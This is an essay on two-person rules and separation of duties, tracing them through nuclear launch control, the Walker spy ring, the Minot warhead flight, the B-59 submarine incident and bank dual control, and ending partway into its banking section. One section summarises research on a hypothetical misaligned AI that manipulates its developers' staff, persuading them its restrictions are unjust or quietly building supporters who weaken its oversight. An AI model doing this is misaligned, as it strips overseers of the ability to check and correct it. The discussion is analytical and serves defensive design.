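# Multi-party authorization and separation of duties against manipulated insiders

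## What requiring a second person is meant to prevent

Multi-party authorization requires a set number of authorized people to approve an action before it takes effect. Armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons, banks to vaults and large payments, and technology companies to sensitive operations on their computer systems. The aim is to stop one person from causing great harm alone. That person may have made a mistake, turned dishonest, or become a manipulated insider, which is someone with legitimate access whom another party has deceived, persuaded, bribed or coerced into misusing it.

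### One request, handled in different ways

Suppose an engineer at a manufacturer wants to copy a secret design file from a restricted server to a portable drive. If her login is the only control, the server confirms that she may read the file and the copy takes a few seconds. Nobody else has to be involved, so anyone who can influence her can get the file.

Under a two-person rule, the server makes no copy until a second authorized person agrees. The rule is multi-party authorization with two people, both present or both acting, and the US military calls it the two-person concept. The colleague may stand beside the engineer or work from another city, but he decides on her specific request to copy a particular file to a particular drive that day. In many versions, the engineer counts as one of the two people, so if someone has already manipulated her, protection depends entirely on the colleague.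 A company that requires approval from two people other than the requester may describe its rule in the same words, but a manipulated request must then get past two people instead of one.

Separation of duties divides one process into steps that different people must perform, so that nobody controls it from start to finish. Now the engineer can file a request but cannot copy anything. The head of the design office approves or rejects requests. A system administrator makes the copy but cannot approve requests, and an auditor who reports to neither of them reads the log. Under the separation of duties entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls, reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* page, the staff who administer access must not also administer the audit. Organizations also have to look across all their systems, since rights that seem harmless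 in two separate systems can add up to control of the whole process.

Four people now handle the engineer's request, but perhaps only the head of the design office considers whether the copy should be made. The administrator checks that an approval exists. The auditor reads the log after the drive has left the building. Separation of duties therefore works well against someone who must carry out every step in secret, but less well against someone who can get a single approval with a convincing story. Under the two-person rule, both people consider the same question, which helps more when the decision itself is the danger.

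Dual control, the banking form of the two-person rule, splits the means of access or approval between two people. If an engineer and her colleague each knew half of the passphrase to an encrypted design file, neither could open it alone, even if a caller had persuaded one of them to try.

A k-of-n threshold rule requires approval from any k of n authorized people. Suppose the manufacturer names five custodians for the file and requires any two of them to approve its release. Ten different pairs can then release it, which helps when people are ill or travelling. It also helps a manipulator, because he can send the engineer to the remaining custodians after one refuses, and the copy is blocked only if at least four of the five refuse.

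### From strongboxes to computers

Requiring a second person is a much older practice than computing. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, found it in nineteenth-century commerce, though some writers date it to the Cold War. In 1855 a British railway company carried gold coins from London towards Paris in safes with two different locks, and kept keys in London and Folkestone so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves still stole the gold, in what became known as the Great Gold Robbery. Pedersen also describes an 1878 Pennsylvania case about a safe-deposit company. After hours, reaching a customer's box required the company's key to the vault and the customer's key to the box. During the day the vault stood open, so the customer's key was enough. Somebody with a key emptied the box, and the state's supreme court held the company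 at fault.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the idea its classic statement in computer security in 1975. "Separation of privilege" is one of eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in their paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that needs only one, and credited R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this matters for computers. Once the mechanism is locked, its owner can keep the keys apart and make different people, organizations or programs responsible for them. From then on, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. Their examples included bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

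An example in the same paper comes close to the problem of the manipulated insider. An airline might deny its reservation agents the power to print passenger lists, so that when a law enforcement agency asks for one, the request has to reach the right level of management. Saltzer and Schroeder also imagined a user who wants a file to change only if two users agree. Standard file permissions had no such setting, so the user would have had to build a protected subsystem, a set of programs that have sole access to the data and apply whatever rule their author chooses. Their glossary also includes a milder device, the "prescript", which is a rule that a person must follow before gaining access and which leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is necessary. A form on which the engineer must give her reasons would be a prescript, because it makes her pause but leaves the decision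 with her.

In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney described how to protect a process, rather than a lock as in separation of privilege. They took their model from commercial practice. They argued that military computer security, which emphasizes keeping secrets from people without clearance, misses what businesses fear most, the falsification of their records. Their integrity model lets users change important records only through approved programs that keep the records consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping does. They called these changes well-formed transactions. The model also requires separation of duty. For instance, whoever certifies such a program may not run it.

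Approved programs are not enough to prevent purchasing fraud, because software can confirm that an invoice matches an order but cannot check whether the goods are in the warehouse. If one employee orders the goods, another confirms delivery and a third pays, a payment for goods that never existed requires at least two dishonest people, or one who can fool a colleague.

In October 1987 specialists met at Bentley College in Massachusetts to discuss Clark and Wilson's paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Some practitioners found the model too narrow. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, examined a widely used product that protected financial transactions and enforced a sensible separation of duty, but met neither Clark and Wilson's rules nor the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers.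 They also gave an example of dynamic separation of duty that mechanisms based on the military criteria could not enforce alone. "Dynamic" means that what a person may do depends on what he has already done. For example, any clerk may enter a payment and any clerk may approve one, but no clerk may do both for the same payment.

### Four kinds of compromised insider

How much a second approver can do depends on how the first was compromised. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) sorts the ways of manipulating an employee into deception, incentivisation and persuasion. The paper is about an AI system that tries to manipulate staff at the company that built it, but the categories apply equally well to a human manipulator. Incentives can be rewards or threats, so there are four kinds of compromised insider: those who have been deceived, rewarded, threatened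 or persuaded.

The deceived engineer acts on a false belief. In explicit deception, the manipulator makes false claims. For example, a caller says he is from the legal department and that a court has ordered the company to hand over the design file. In implicit deception, the manipulator leaves out contrary evidence. The caller might mention a real court order but omit that a judge suspended it last week. Either way, the engineer thinks she is doing her job. A second person with his own source of facts helps most against deception, because he can call the legal department and uncover it in five minutes.

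Bribery and coercion both count as incentivisation, because both change what it is rational for the target to do. The bribed engineer knows that the copy is wrong. The two-person rule makes her plan harder, because she must either lie to her colleague, which makes him a deceived insider, or offer him a share and risk that he reports her. The coerced engineer also knows that the copy is wrong, but she is acting against her will, perhaps because someone has threatened her family. Her colleague's refusal might give her a way out, or it might lead that person to carry out the threat, and she may not know which when she asks him.

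Persuasion, by contrast, changes the engineer's beliefs or values until she acts of her own volition. It may appeal to reasons that at least look valid, which Dassanayake and colleagues call rational persuasion, or exploit social, emotional or cognitive biases. Suppose that over several months somebody convinces her that the design hides a danger to the public and that a journalist must get a copy. Nobody has paid or threatened her. She knows the company forbids copying the design, but she thinks the company is wrong.

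An engineer who has been persuaded that she is doing the right thing may feel no guilt, and so show none of the nervousness or concealment that usually comes from believing one is doing wrong. A bribed engineer runs a risk each time she approaches a colleague, but the persuaded one may make her case openly because she thinks any decent colleague would want to hear it. The colleague then hears the argument from someone he trusts and who believes it, and he may never meet the person who devised it.

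Dassanayake and colleagues describe two hypothetical versions of this. In one, an AI system convinces employees that it deserves moral consideration and that its restrictions are therefore unjust, and they passionately advocate for it in good faith. In the other, the system earns credibility through months of useful safety research and gathers an informal network of supporters who believe they are advancing safety while they weaken the checks on the system. The paper cites experiments in which language models matched or beat people at persuasion, but it acknowledges that nobody had yet tested whether a model could manipulate people into something like disabling oversight.

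Open recruitment also helps the defender. A colleague who hears the argument can check it, dispute it or take it to someone else, which he cannot do with a bribe he never learns about. The persuaded person is sometimes right, but the colleague can infer very little from her sincerity either way, so he has to look at the request.

### When the second person adds protection

For that to work, each approver must judge the request independently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *two-person control* as continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorized people, each of whom must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures. US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, set a looser requirement, that a task should fail unless two people take part in it. Its example was two bank officials signing a large cashier's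 check. Pedersen objected that this example leaves out what the act of signing protects.

For privileged commands, the US control catalogue's guidance, reprinted in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, calls for approval by two authorized individuals but does not mention their competence. For system changes, the text in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* adds that both need the skills and expertise to tell whether a change correctly implements the approved request. This requirement covers only the implementation, so a skilled reviewer could confirm that the change matches the request without asking whether anyone should have approved it.

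The engineer's colleague needs to know what the file contains and what would be a legitimate reason to copy it. He also needs time to check her reason, and he has to be able to refuse without suffering for it. If he agrees because she is senior to him, only one person has judged whether the file should be copied.

Competent approvers can still fail together, so their failures must also not have a common cause, meaning a single event or influence that makes several approvers fail at once. Much of the confidence in a second approval depends on the independence assumption, the premise that one approver's failure does not make another's more likely. If each of two approvers wrongly consents to one request in a hundred, both wrongly consent to one in ten thousand only when their errors are unrelated.

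Official guidance often rests on a slightly different premise. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* guideline states that malicious collusion between two or more authorized people is much less likely than misconduct by one person alone. That is plausible, but collusion means knowing cooperation between people who are supposed to check one another. A caller could get both people's approval without collusion by showing the same forged court order to the engineer and then to her colleague, or by making an argument that convinces them both.

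Coercion can work on both people, as it did in the two robberies that Pedersen begins with. In 1983 six armed men entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport and poured flammable liquid over the two guards who each knew part of the vault combination. They left with three tons of gold. An employee working with the gang had told them which guards to threaten. In 2004 robbers in Northern Ireland took relatives of two Northern Bank officials hostage, and the officials, who both had keys to the vault, let the robbers in after closing time. The bank lost £26.5 million. Brink's-Mat had divided the combination properly and the two guards had not colluded, but the same men threatened both of them in the same way.

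The two requirements can conflict. The colleague needs information to judge the request, and the easiest person to ask is the engineer, who will pass on whatever misled her. The people with enough expertise to judge a secret design are also likely to be few and in daily contact. Rotating the approvers, which the US catalogue suggests as a guard against collusion, makes it harder to manipulate a particular pair in advance, but it does little if the same manager or memo reaches everyone in the rotation. In the court order case, the colleague does better to ring the legal department himself, on a number he already had, because his decision then rests on information the caller did not supply.

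## Two-person control of nuclear weapons

A US missile crew that receives a launch order is in a similar position to the colleague who heard about the court order. The message might be false, so the crew check it against something they already hold. Unlike the colleague, they also need people in another place to reach the same conclusion before a launch can happen.

### A launch order reaches a Minuteman crew

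The Minuteman III is the US Air Force's land-based intercontinental missile. Two officers control ten missiles from an underground launch control centre, and a squadron has five such centres. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* traces an order through one of these centres, Delta One, which is now part of a historic site.

When an alarm sounds and a coded message comes over the loudspeaker, two officers check whether the message is genuine. They open a sealed authenticator, an envelope with a code inside, and must both agree that this code matches the one in the message. The crew keep the envelopes in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one lock, so neither can get at the codes alone.

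Each officer then takes a launch key. At Delta One the keys lay in a small red safe above the deputy commander's control panel. The officers strapped themselves into their chairs, and the deputy repeated each letter of the code as the commander called it out. Then they turned their keys together. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. *The myth of the big red button*, a more recent Air Force article by Wiese, describes a crew turning a key and three other switches at the same moment. The crew must first enable the missile with a code, a step one officer compared to cocking a pistol.

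All this produces only one launch vote. A missile needs two, from separate crews, although the second can also come from an airborne command centre. A crew can vote to launch any missile in its squadron, according to Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. The squadron has a 2-of-5 threshold rule, like the one for the manufacturer's five custodians, except that each custodian is a pair of officers. To start a launch through underground crews alone, a manipulator would have to win over at least four people in two places, and would still need the code.

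Wiese reports that the crew of one centre can also try to inhibit a launch and that several other centres can override it, though he does not give the number. The Air Force wants to prevent any launch that the president has not ordered and to ensure that any launch he does order takes place. A firm veto for every crew would help prevent unauthorized launches but would let one bribed or frightened crew block an authorized one. For the same reason, an aircraft can launch the missiles by radio even if someone has compromised every crew in the missile complex.

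The second vote protects well against a crew that acts without an order, but much less well against a false order that passes authentication, because every crew would receive the same message and check it the same way.

### Presence, codes and authority

According to an Air Force instruction quoted in *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018), the two-person rule is meant to ensure that nobody working alone can mishandle a nuclear weapon or one of its critical parts, whether by mistake or on purpose. The rule therefore applies to maintenance as well as to launching. The practice is older than nuclear weapons, but it is hard to date when nuclear forces adopted it. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, listed the rule's history among the things still missing from his entry.

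A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. The idea grew out of worry about American bombs on allied airfields. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, quotes a report by Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, about a visit to bases in Germany and Turkey. The visitors found aircraft on the runway with foreign pilots in the cockpits and fully operational nuclear weapons on board. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot suddenly tried to take off, and one of the visitors told him to shoot the bomb.

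Kennedy's National Security Action Memorandum 160 ordered technical controls on the roughly 7,000 American nuclear weapons then with NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. Officials presented this to Congress as protection against foreigners, but Wiesner was more worried about American officers. A commander under attack might decide that Washington would let him use the bomb if it knew how bad things were. Nobody would have to bribe or threaten such a man, and a second officer in the same bunker might well agree with him, but they could not use the weapon if neither had the code.

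The locks spread slowly. Development began in about 1961, but twenty years later about half of the US warheads in Europe still had four-digit locks. Bruce Blair, a nuclear weapons expert, claimed that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, resisted the policy and kept its Minuteman authorization codes at eight zeros until 1977. Others say that the zeros were only a "use control" code. If Blair was right, the code gave hardly any protection for years against the people it was supposed to restrain, and safety depended on the two-person rule.

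In the United States, only the president has the legal authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. That authority comes from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, which is much older than nuclear weapons. Under the US rule of "authorization, environment, intent", a weapon should detonate only if the president or a lawful successor has authorized its use, its sensors have detected the right physical conditions (such as zero gravity for a missile warhead), and the officer in command has clearly signalled intent. The launch keys signal the crew's intent but give the crew no authority of their own.

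### Where the rule stops

Nobody below the president may approach a nuclear weapon alone, but the president can order its use without a second person's consent. An officer in Wiese's article said that the weapon system has no single point of failure, which may be true of the equipment and the crews but is not true of the decision to use them.

The crews' checks cannot make up for this, because authentication only establishes where an order came from. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives a simplified example. A commander and a subordinate secretly agree that a genuine order is a three-digit number that leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. Even numbers mean an attack on Russia and odd numbers an attack on China, so 012 and 686 mean Russia, and 349 means China. An enemy who knows the scheme but not the secret has about a 1 in 337 chance of inventing a valid order. But if he intercepts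 012, he can add 337 to get 349 and send the missiles to China.

A better code can prevent that substitution. But if someone has deceived the commander himself, perhaps with a false report of an incoming attack, his order will still leave a remainder of 12, and the subordinate will correctly conclude that it is genuine.

The journalist Ron Rosenbaum has pointed out that nothing in the procedure tests whether the person giving the order is sane. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. There are serious reasons not to leave that judgment to missile crews, who have minutes to act and know little about the wider situation. Deterrence also depends on enemies believing that the crews will obey. But without that check, the two-person rule does not protect against a president who has been deceived or persuaded into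 ordering a launch, however many people turn keys afterwards.

Britain leaves more of the decision to officers at sea. Its government worried that, under the American system, a submarine commander could be unable to arm his missiles if an attack had killed the president and his successors. British submarines therefore carry the arming material in safes controlled by their officers, along with a letter from the prime minister about when to use the weapons. If the officers agree, they can fire. On American submarines, some of the keys are in safes whose combination arrives only with the launch order. The British system is less vulnerable to the loss of the government, but it relies more on the judgment of the officers, who may all have the same limited information. During the Cuban missile crisis, three senior officers on the Soviet submarine B-59 also had to agree before it could fire a nuclear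 torpedo, and one refused.

### Cryptographic keys after the Walker case

Authentication is useless if an enemy has the codes, so military forces also apply two-person control to cryptographic keys, the secret settings for encrypting, reading and authenticating messages. Sealed authenticators are related material, and the U.S. Navy's key-handling manual, *EKMS-1B*, refers to them as two-person controlled.

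Keys need this protection partly because a spy can copy one and put it back, leaving nothing missing at the next inventory. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold cryptographic material to the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. The other main member of his ring was his friend Jerry Whitworth, also a former Navy communications specialist. The FBI arrested both men in May 1985, along with Walker's son and brother.

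The Navy then tried to reduce both the number of people with access to secrets and the time anyone spent alone with them. About 900,000 of the million people in the Department of the Navy held security clearances. Navy Secretary John Lehman announced that he would cut that number by 10 percent and eventually by half, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*. He also called for strict enforcement of an existing rule that two people be present when secret documents are destroyed. The rule matters because someone who destroys documents alone can keep a few and record them as destroyed.

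The military protects keys with a practice it calls two-person integrity, which requires two authorized people to be present whenever anyone handles the material and two combination locks on the container. A commenter signing as Boyd on the security writer Schneier's blog (2005) recalled that after Walker's arrest, his colleagues were in two groups. One group had the combination to the outer safe and the other had the combination to a second safe inside it, so somebody from each group always had to be available, which he called a scheduling nightmare. His recollection cannot establish what the whole Navy did, but it shows why people might be tempted to relax such a rule.

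A second person would have made Walker's work much harder, since he would have had to copy keys in front of a colleague or recruit that colleague. Recruitment was possible, as Walker showed when he recruited Whitworth. If the Navy had happened to pair the two men, the same spy ring would have had both combinations.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The pilots did not know the warheads were on board. Several groups should have discovered them before take-off.

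The plan was to move twelve cruise missiles without warheads, six on a pylon under each wing. Staff at Minot replaced one of the scheduled pylons with another whose components were closer to their expiry dates. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), this change appeared in the movement plan but not in the documents for daily work. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*, it appeared on informal slides but not on the official schedule. Either way, the crews who came for the missiles used a list that still named the original pylon, and nobody had removed the warheads from its missiles.

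The two kinds of missile looked the same from outside, and Minot stored them together. To tell them apart, someone had to look through a small window in each missile. Crews used to mark a pylon without warheads by putting placards on several sides and orange cones around it, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper.

On the morning of 29 August, a crew opened the storage shelter. They should have spent about 45 minutes checking the status of every missile before anyone did anything else. The crew did not examine every missile, and the convoy crew began attaching the trailer while the inspection was still under way. The Board found that crews had got into the habit of doing both at once to save time. The convoy crew then left without checking for themselves what the missiles carried.

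The munitions control centre cleared the move at about 9:25. Its staff had not checked a database that would have shown one pylon was not ready, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007). The trailers passed a security checkpoint, where nobody looked at the missiles either.

At the aircraft, the crew chief signed for the load without checking it. The Board thought that the procedures required him to verify the payload, but Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the Air Force, found no such requirement for a flight that was supposed to be non-nuclear. They added that he had no training in nuclear weapons. The loading crew also did not check the missiles' status, but that step had been removed from the loading checklist during the previous ten years.

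The bomber stood at Minot overnight. In the morning, its radar navigator inspected only the right-hand pylon, the one without warheads, and Spencer and colleagues report that he looked at just one missile there. A second navigator should have made the same inspection but did not. The aircraft took off at 8:40, landed at Barksdale at 11:23 and stood there for about nine hours. According to a U.S. Air Force timeline, a crew at Barksdale found the warheads between 8:37 and 8:50 that evening, when they followed their checklist and looked through the window of each missile.

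Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures to a shared assumption that this was a routine job with non-nuclear missiles. Each handover would also have made the assumption easier to accept. The convoy crew could suppose that the people in the shelter had checked, and by the time the navigator arrived, several groups had apparently accepted the load. It is harder to know what the airmen were thinking. When reporters repeatedly asked what reasons the airmen had given, Major General Richard Newton spoke of inattention and poor supervision. The Board learned from discussions with other crews that some of them did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant physically looking at it.

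*Nuclear Command and Control* uses Minot to illustrate how the independence assumption can fail when people rely on one another and become less careful. Nobody at Minot was trying to deceive anyone, but a forged work order could have given the crews the same false belief.

That belief also affected the security around the aircraft. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing, published as *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell testified that the weapons had always been in the hands of American airmen. He also acknowledged that the Air Force normally puts extra guards around an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. Nobody knew the weapons were there, so nobody could order those guards.

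The Defense Science Board recommended storing nuclear weapons separately from other missiles. It also wanted the Air Force to have crews again verify serial numbers and sign a formal document at every handover of a bomber weapon, as they still did for the warheads of intercontinental missiles. The person taking custody would then have to look at the weapon before accepting the last crew's word for what it was.

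## Cases in which a second officer's refusal mattered

At Minot, any of several people could have kept the bomber on the ground by inspecting the missiles properly. Vasily Arkhipov, a second officer on the Soviet submarine B-59, seems to have checked more carefully on 27 October 1962. Many people credit him with preventing a nuclear war by refusing to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo. The evidence that he helped to stop something dangerous is fairly good, but the evidence that anyone needed his consent is much weaker.

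### What the witnesses reported

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left northern Russia for Cuba on 1 October. The US Navy, which was blockading Cuba, did not know that each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. American ships dropped practice depth charges to tell submarines to surface. Washington had explained this signal to Moscow, but the submarine commanders later said they never got the message, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a non-governmental group at George Washington University. Some of the explosions were louder than the Navy intended. A lieutenant from one destroyer recalled that his crew had packed live hand grenades into toilet roll tubes so that they would go off beside a submarine's hull.

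Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intelligence group on B-59, describes about four hours of this in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The compartments were at 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and thought that war might already have started. He ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to get it ready, shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all." Then he controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov mentions no vote or refusal, and he describes no role for Arkhipov beyond this consultation.

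When Orlov's story came up at a conference in Havana in October 2002, Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, told the audience that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", though he called this a sound bite, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Later that month, Burr and Blanton (2002) were more careful in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, which described Orlov's claim about the order as controversial and reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe it.

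Arkhipov left one public account, a talk in Moscow (Arkhipov 1997, *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*), which put the dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced. An American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, blinded the men there with searchlights and opened fire. He said a commander might have dived at once, and once the boat was under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or past it. By his account, Savitsky was too dazed to give any order, and when he could see again it was clear that the shots were missing. Arkhipov left out his own part and avoided the subject of the nuclear torpedo. He was angry about the newspaper article that had revealed the incident, which he considered a smear on the Soviet armed forces, so his silence is poor evidence either way.

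Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a fuller account in a 2012 interview with Svetlana Savranskaya, who runs the National Security Archive's Russian programmes. According to the Archive's summary (National Security Archive, 2022), Ketov said that Savitsky panicked on the tower and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. Ketov said the order never reached the torpedo officer. However, he was not on B-59, and the Archive points out that neither he nor Orlov witnessed the exchange on the tower.

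The recollections of two other B-59 crew members, the navigator Viktor Mikhailov and the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko, suggest that Orlov and Ketov were describing different episodes. Serhii Plokhy used these recollections in his book *Nuclear Folly*. According to Peace News's summary of them, Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the boat was submerged, changed his mind and surfaced, then gave the order again when the aircraft appeared. This sequence would reconcile much of the testimony.

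Two accounts of the same book leave it unclear who stopped the second order. In the Peace News summary, Savitsky had already reached the control room, and Arkhipov shouted down to him after reading an apology flashed from the destroyer USS Cony. In the American Scholar's review, *Nuclear Folly*, the signals officer blocked Savitsky's way down, so both Savitsky and Arkhipov saw the apology. If Savitsky read it himself, he may have needed much less persuading.

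Gary Slaughter, the Cony's 23-year-old communications officer, sent the apology. In Task & Purpose's *A Soviet Nuclear Torpedo, An American Destroyer, And The Cuban Missile Crisis*, he recalls that a plane dropped blinding flares and that B-59 swung round until its forward torpedo tubes pointed at his ship. After he signalled, the submarine acknowledged the message and turned away. His account is evidence from outside the Soviet crew that Savitsky took the flares for an attack and that the signals ended the alarm. Slaughter could not know what the officers on the tower were saying to each other, and he learned about the nuclear torpedo only decades later.

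Documents from the time add little. American deck logs record the pursuit and the surfacing. A report the Soviet commanders drafted in December 1962, probably in Arkhipov's words, mentions no incident on B-59. As of 2022, Russia had not declassified its files on the submarines' mission.

### Whether anyone needed Arkhipov's consent

In the popular version, each captain needed the consent of all three senior officers on board. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives this version but warns that the details are controversial. According to a 2022 news report on the National Security Archive's website, Savranskaya has also said that two other officers would have had to confirm the captain's order, but the report does not give her source.

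Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, gave a different account in Arms Control Wonk's *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (2010). He wrote that the three officers were supposed to check with Moscow before using the torpedo, but had privately agreed that if they could not, they would fire only by unanimous vote. In his account, two voted to fire and Arkhipov voted against. Krepon cited no document, and he warned that oral histories are only as reliable as the storytellers' memories. He later acknowledged, in his review of Plokhy's book for Arms Control Wonk, *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, that Plokhy does not confirm the vote.

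The surviving instructions cover when a captain could fire. Arkhipov quoted battle instructions that allowed conventional weapons on the order of the navy's commander-in-chief or in response to an armed attack. The National Security Archive describes spoken instructions telling captains to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Neither set of instructions included a role for a second officer, although a separate rule could have. If these were the instructions, Savitsky had no authority to fire the nuclear torpedo, whatever his colleagues thought, because nobody had holed B-59.

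Arkhipov was chief of staff of the whole brigade and was on B-59 "merely by chance", Sherwin writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*. The brigade had four submarines and one chief of staff, so a standing rule could not have required his consent on every boat. It might have required the consent of whichever senior officers were aboard. Or people who heard that three officers had conferred may later have remembered the consultation as a vote.

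Arkhipov does not seem to have used the authorization rule, whatever it was. In Ketov's version, he persuades Savitsky not to fire. In Plokhy's account, in *The world's narrow escape from nuclear war*, he calls off the order. In neither does Savitsky ask for Arkhipov's consent and fail to get it. Rank and persuasion are enough to explain the outcome, though a formal veto might have mattered if persuasion had failed. The rule would have had to require unanimity, because on Krepon's count of two votes to one, a 2-of-3 threshold would have let Savitsky fire.

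Arkhipov's standing gave him an advantage that a second officer cannot count on. Accounts differ on whether he was Savitsky's equal or his superior, but he was certainly not a subordinate. Orlov, by contrast, was 25 and had never been on such a mission. When he first came aboard with instructions to help keep the submarine secure, Savitsky asked him sarcastically how he was going to do it. Savitsky probably would not have turned back on the stairs for Orlov.

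Arkhipov's other advantage was that he could see more than Savitsky. Under water, all three senior officers had breathed the same air, heard the same explosions and lost radio contact with Moscow, so they were very prone to the same mistakes. But Arkhipov did not follow Savitsky straight below from the tower, where he could check the captain's belief against a flashing light on an American ship.

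### If the torpedo had gone off

Estimates of the warhead's power range from 10 to 15 kilotons. The Soviet Union tested the weapon in 1957 but never released the results. According to the passage of Plokhy's book reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Folly* (2021), the torpedo would almost certainly have destroyed any ship it hit and significantly damaged the rest of the American group. B-59 would probably have sunk too, since the Cony was cruising about 200 feet away.

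Burr and Blanton state that the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons, and its aircraft carriers had nuclear depth charges on board. Plokhy also thinks Kennedy would have had few other options. Sherwin goes further and concludes that Arkhipov's presence averted a global nuclear war.

A nuclear reply at sea seems likely. It is much harder to judge whether the war would then have spread to cities. Dozens of American bombers were in the air with nuclear weapons, but both leaders were looking for a way out. On the same day, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, and Kennedy rejected his military chiefs' advice to bomb. Losing a warship and its crew to a nuclear weapon would have put him under far more pressure.

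It is also uncertain how close Savitsky came to firing. Several men would have had to carry out his order, and he had already withdrawn a similar one. Burr and Blanton thought the submarine commanders were unlikely to use a nuclear weapon deliberately because they were disciplined. Orlov himself considered an accident the greater danger, because exhausted men were handling weapons while machinery was failing around them. A consent rule does little to prevent accidents, since they can happen without anyone's approval.

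### An officer who cited the rule

On another submarine in the brigade, B-130, a subordinate did object on the basis of a rule. According to Peter Huchthausen's book *October Fury*, as cited by Burr and Blanton, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one, while American destroyers were dropping charges around them. The officer responsible for the weapon's security warned him that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters, and Shumkov then heard that the man had fainted.

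This is closer to what a designer of two-person rules would want. The officer didn't need special insight into the enemy or seniority over his captain, because he could point to a condition that neither of them had the power to waive. But his objection may not have prevented anything. Shumkov told his men he had never intended to use the torpedo, since "we would go up with it if we did". In this account, he gave the order to impress the political officer.

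The rule is clearer in the B-130 case, though the threat was more serious on B-59. Neither case shows that a required second consent stopped a captain who was determined to fire.

### The refusals that people remember

The U-2 shot down that day may be a case in which a second officer went along. The news report on the National Security Archive's website attributes the order to two Soviet generals in Cuba, who gave it without Moscow's approval. Sherwin mentions a single Soviet commander and says that Fidel Castro, who expected an American attack within 72 hours, had badgered him into acting. If there were two generals, either could have objected, but apparently neither did. Castro had been pressing the Soviet command with a sincere and urgent argument, much as an outsider might press the engineer with the design file.

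Far fewer people have heard of those generals than of Arkhipov. People remember a refusal that seems to have averted a disaster, but they pay little attention to an officer's agreement when they recount what followed. If Arkhipov had agreed with Savitsky and the torpedo had exploded, 27 October would be the date a nuclear war began, and nobody would cite B-59 to show that a second officer helps. A list of celebrated refusals therefore cannot show how often second officers refuse, because it would omit the bad orders they went along with, even if those were nine out of ten.

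Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction. The submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost 40 years, and it came out because Orlov talked to a journalist. Other officers may have talked a superior out of an order and never mentioned it, perhaps to protect him. Counting only known refusals could make second officers look less useful than they are. To work out how often they stop a bad order, a historian would need a record of all such orders, including those a superior dropped after a private conversation and those both officers had good reason to keep secret.

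## Dual control in banking and what a second check catches

Bank staff send payments to a second person to check all day. Nearly all of those payments are correct, so checkers get used to finding nothing wrong.

### A wire transfer from entry to release

Suppose a manufacturer asks its bank to wire $4 million to a supplier abroad. A wire is hard to recover once sent, so the bank puts its main controls before release. It uses maker-checker, a procedure in which one person enters a transaction and another must approve it. The maker confirms that the instruction came from someone entitled to give it, then enters the supplier's name, the account number, the amount and the date. The payment system saves her entry as pending without sending any money.

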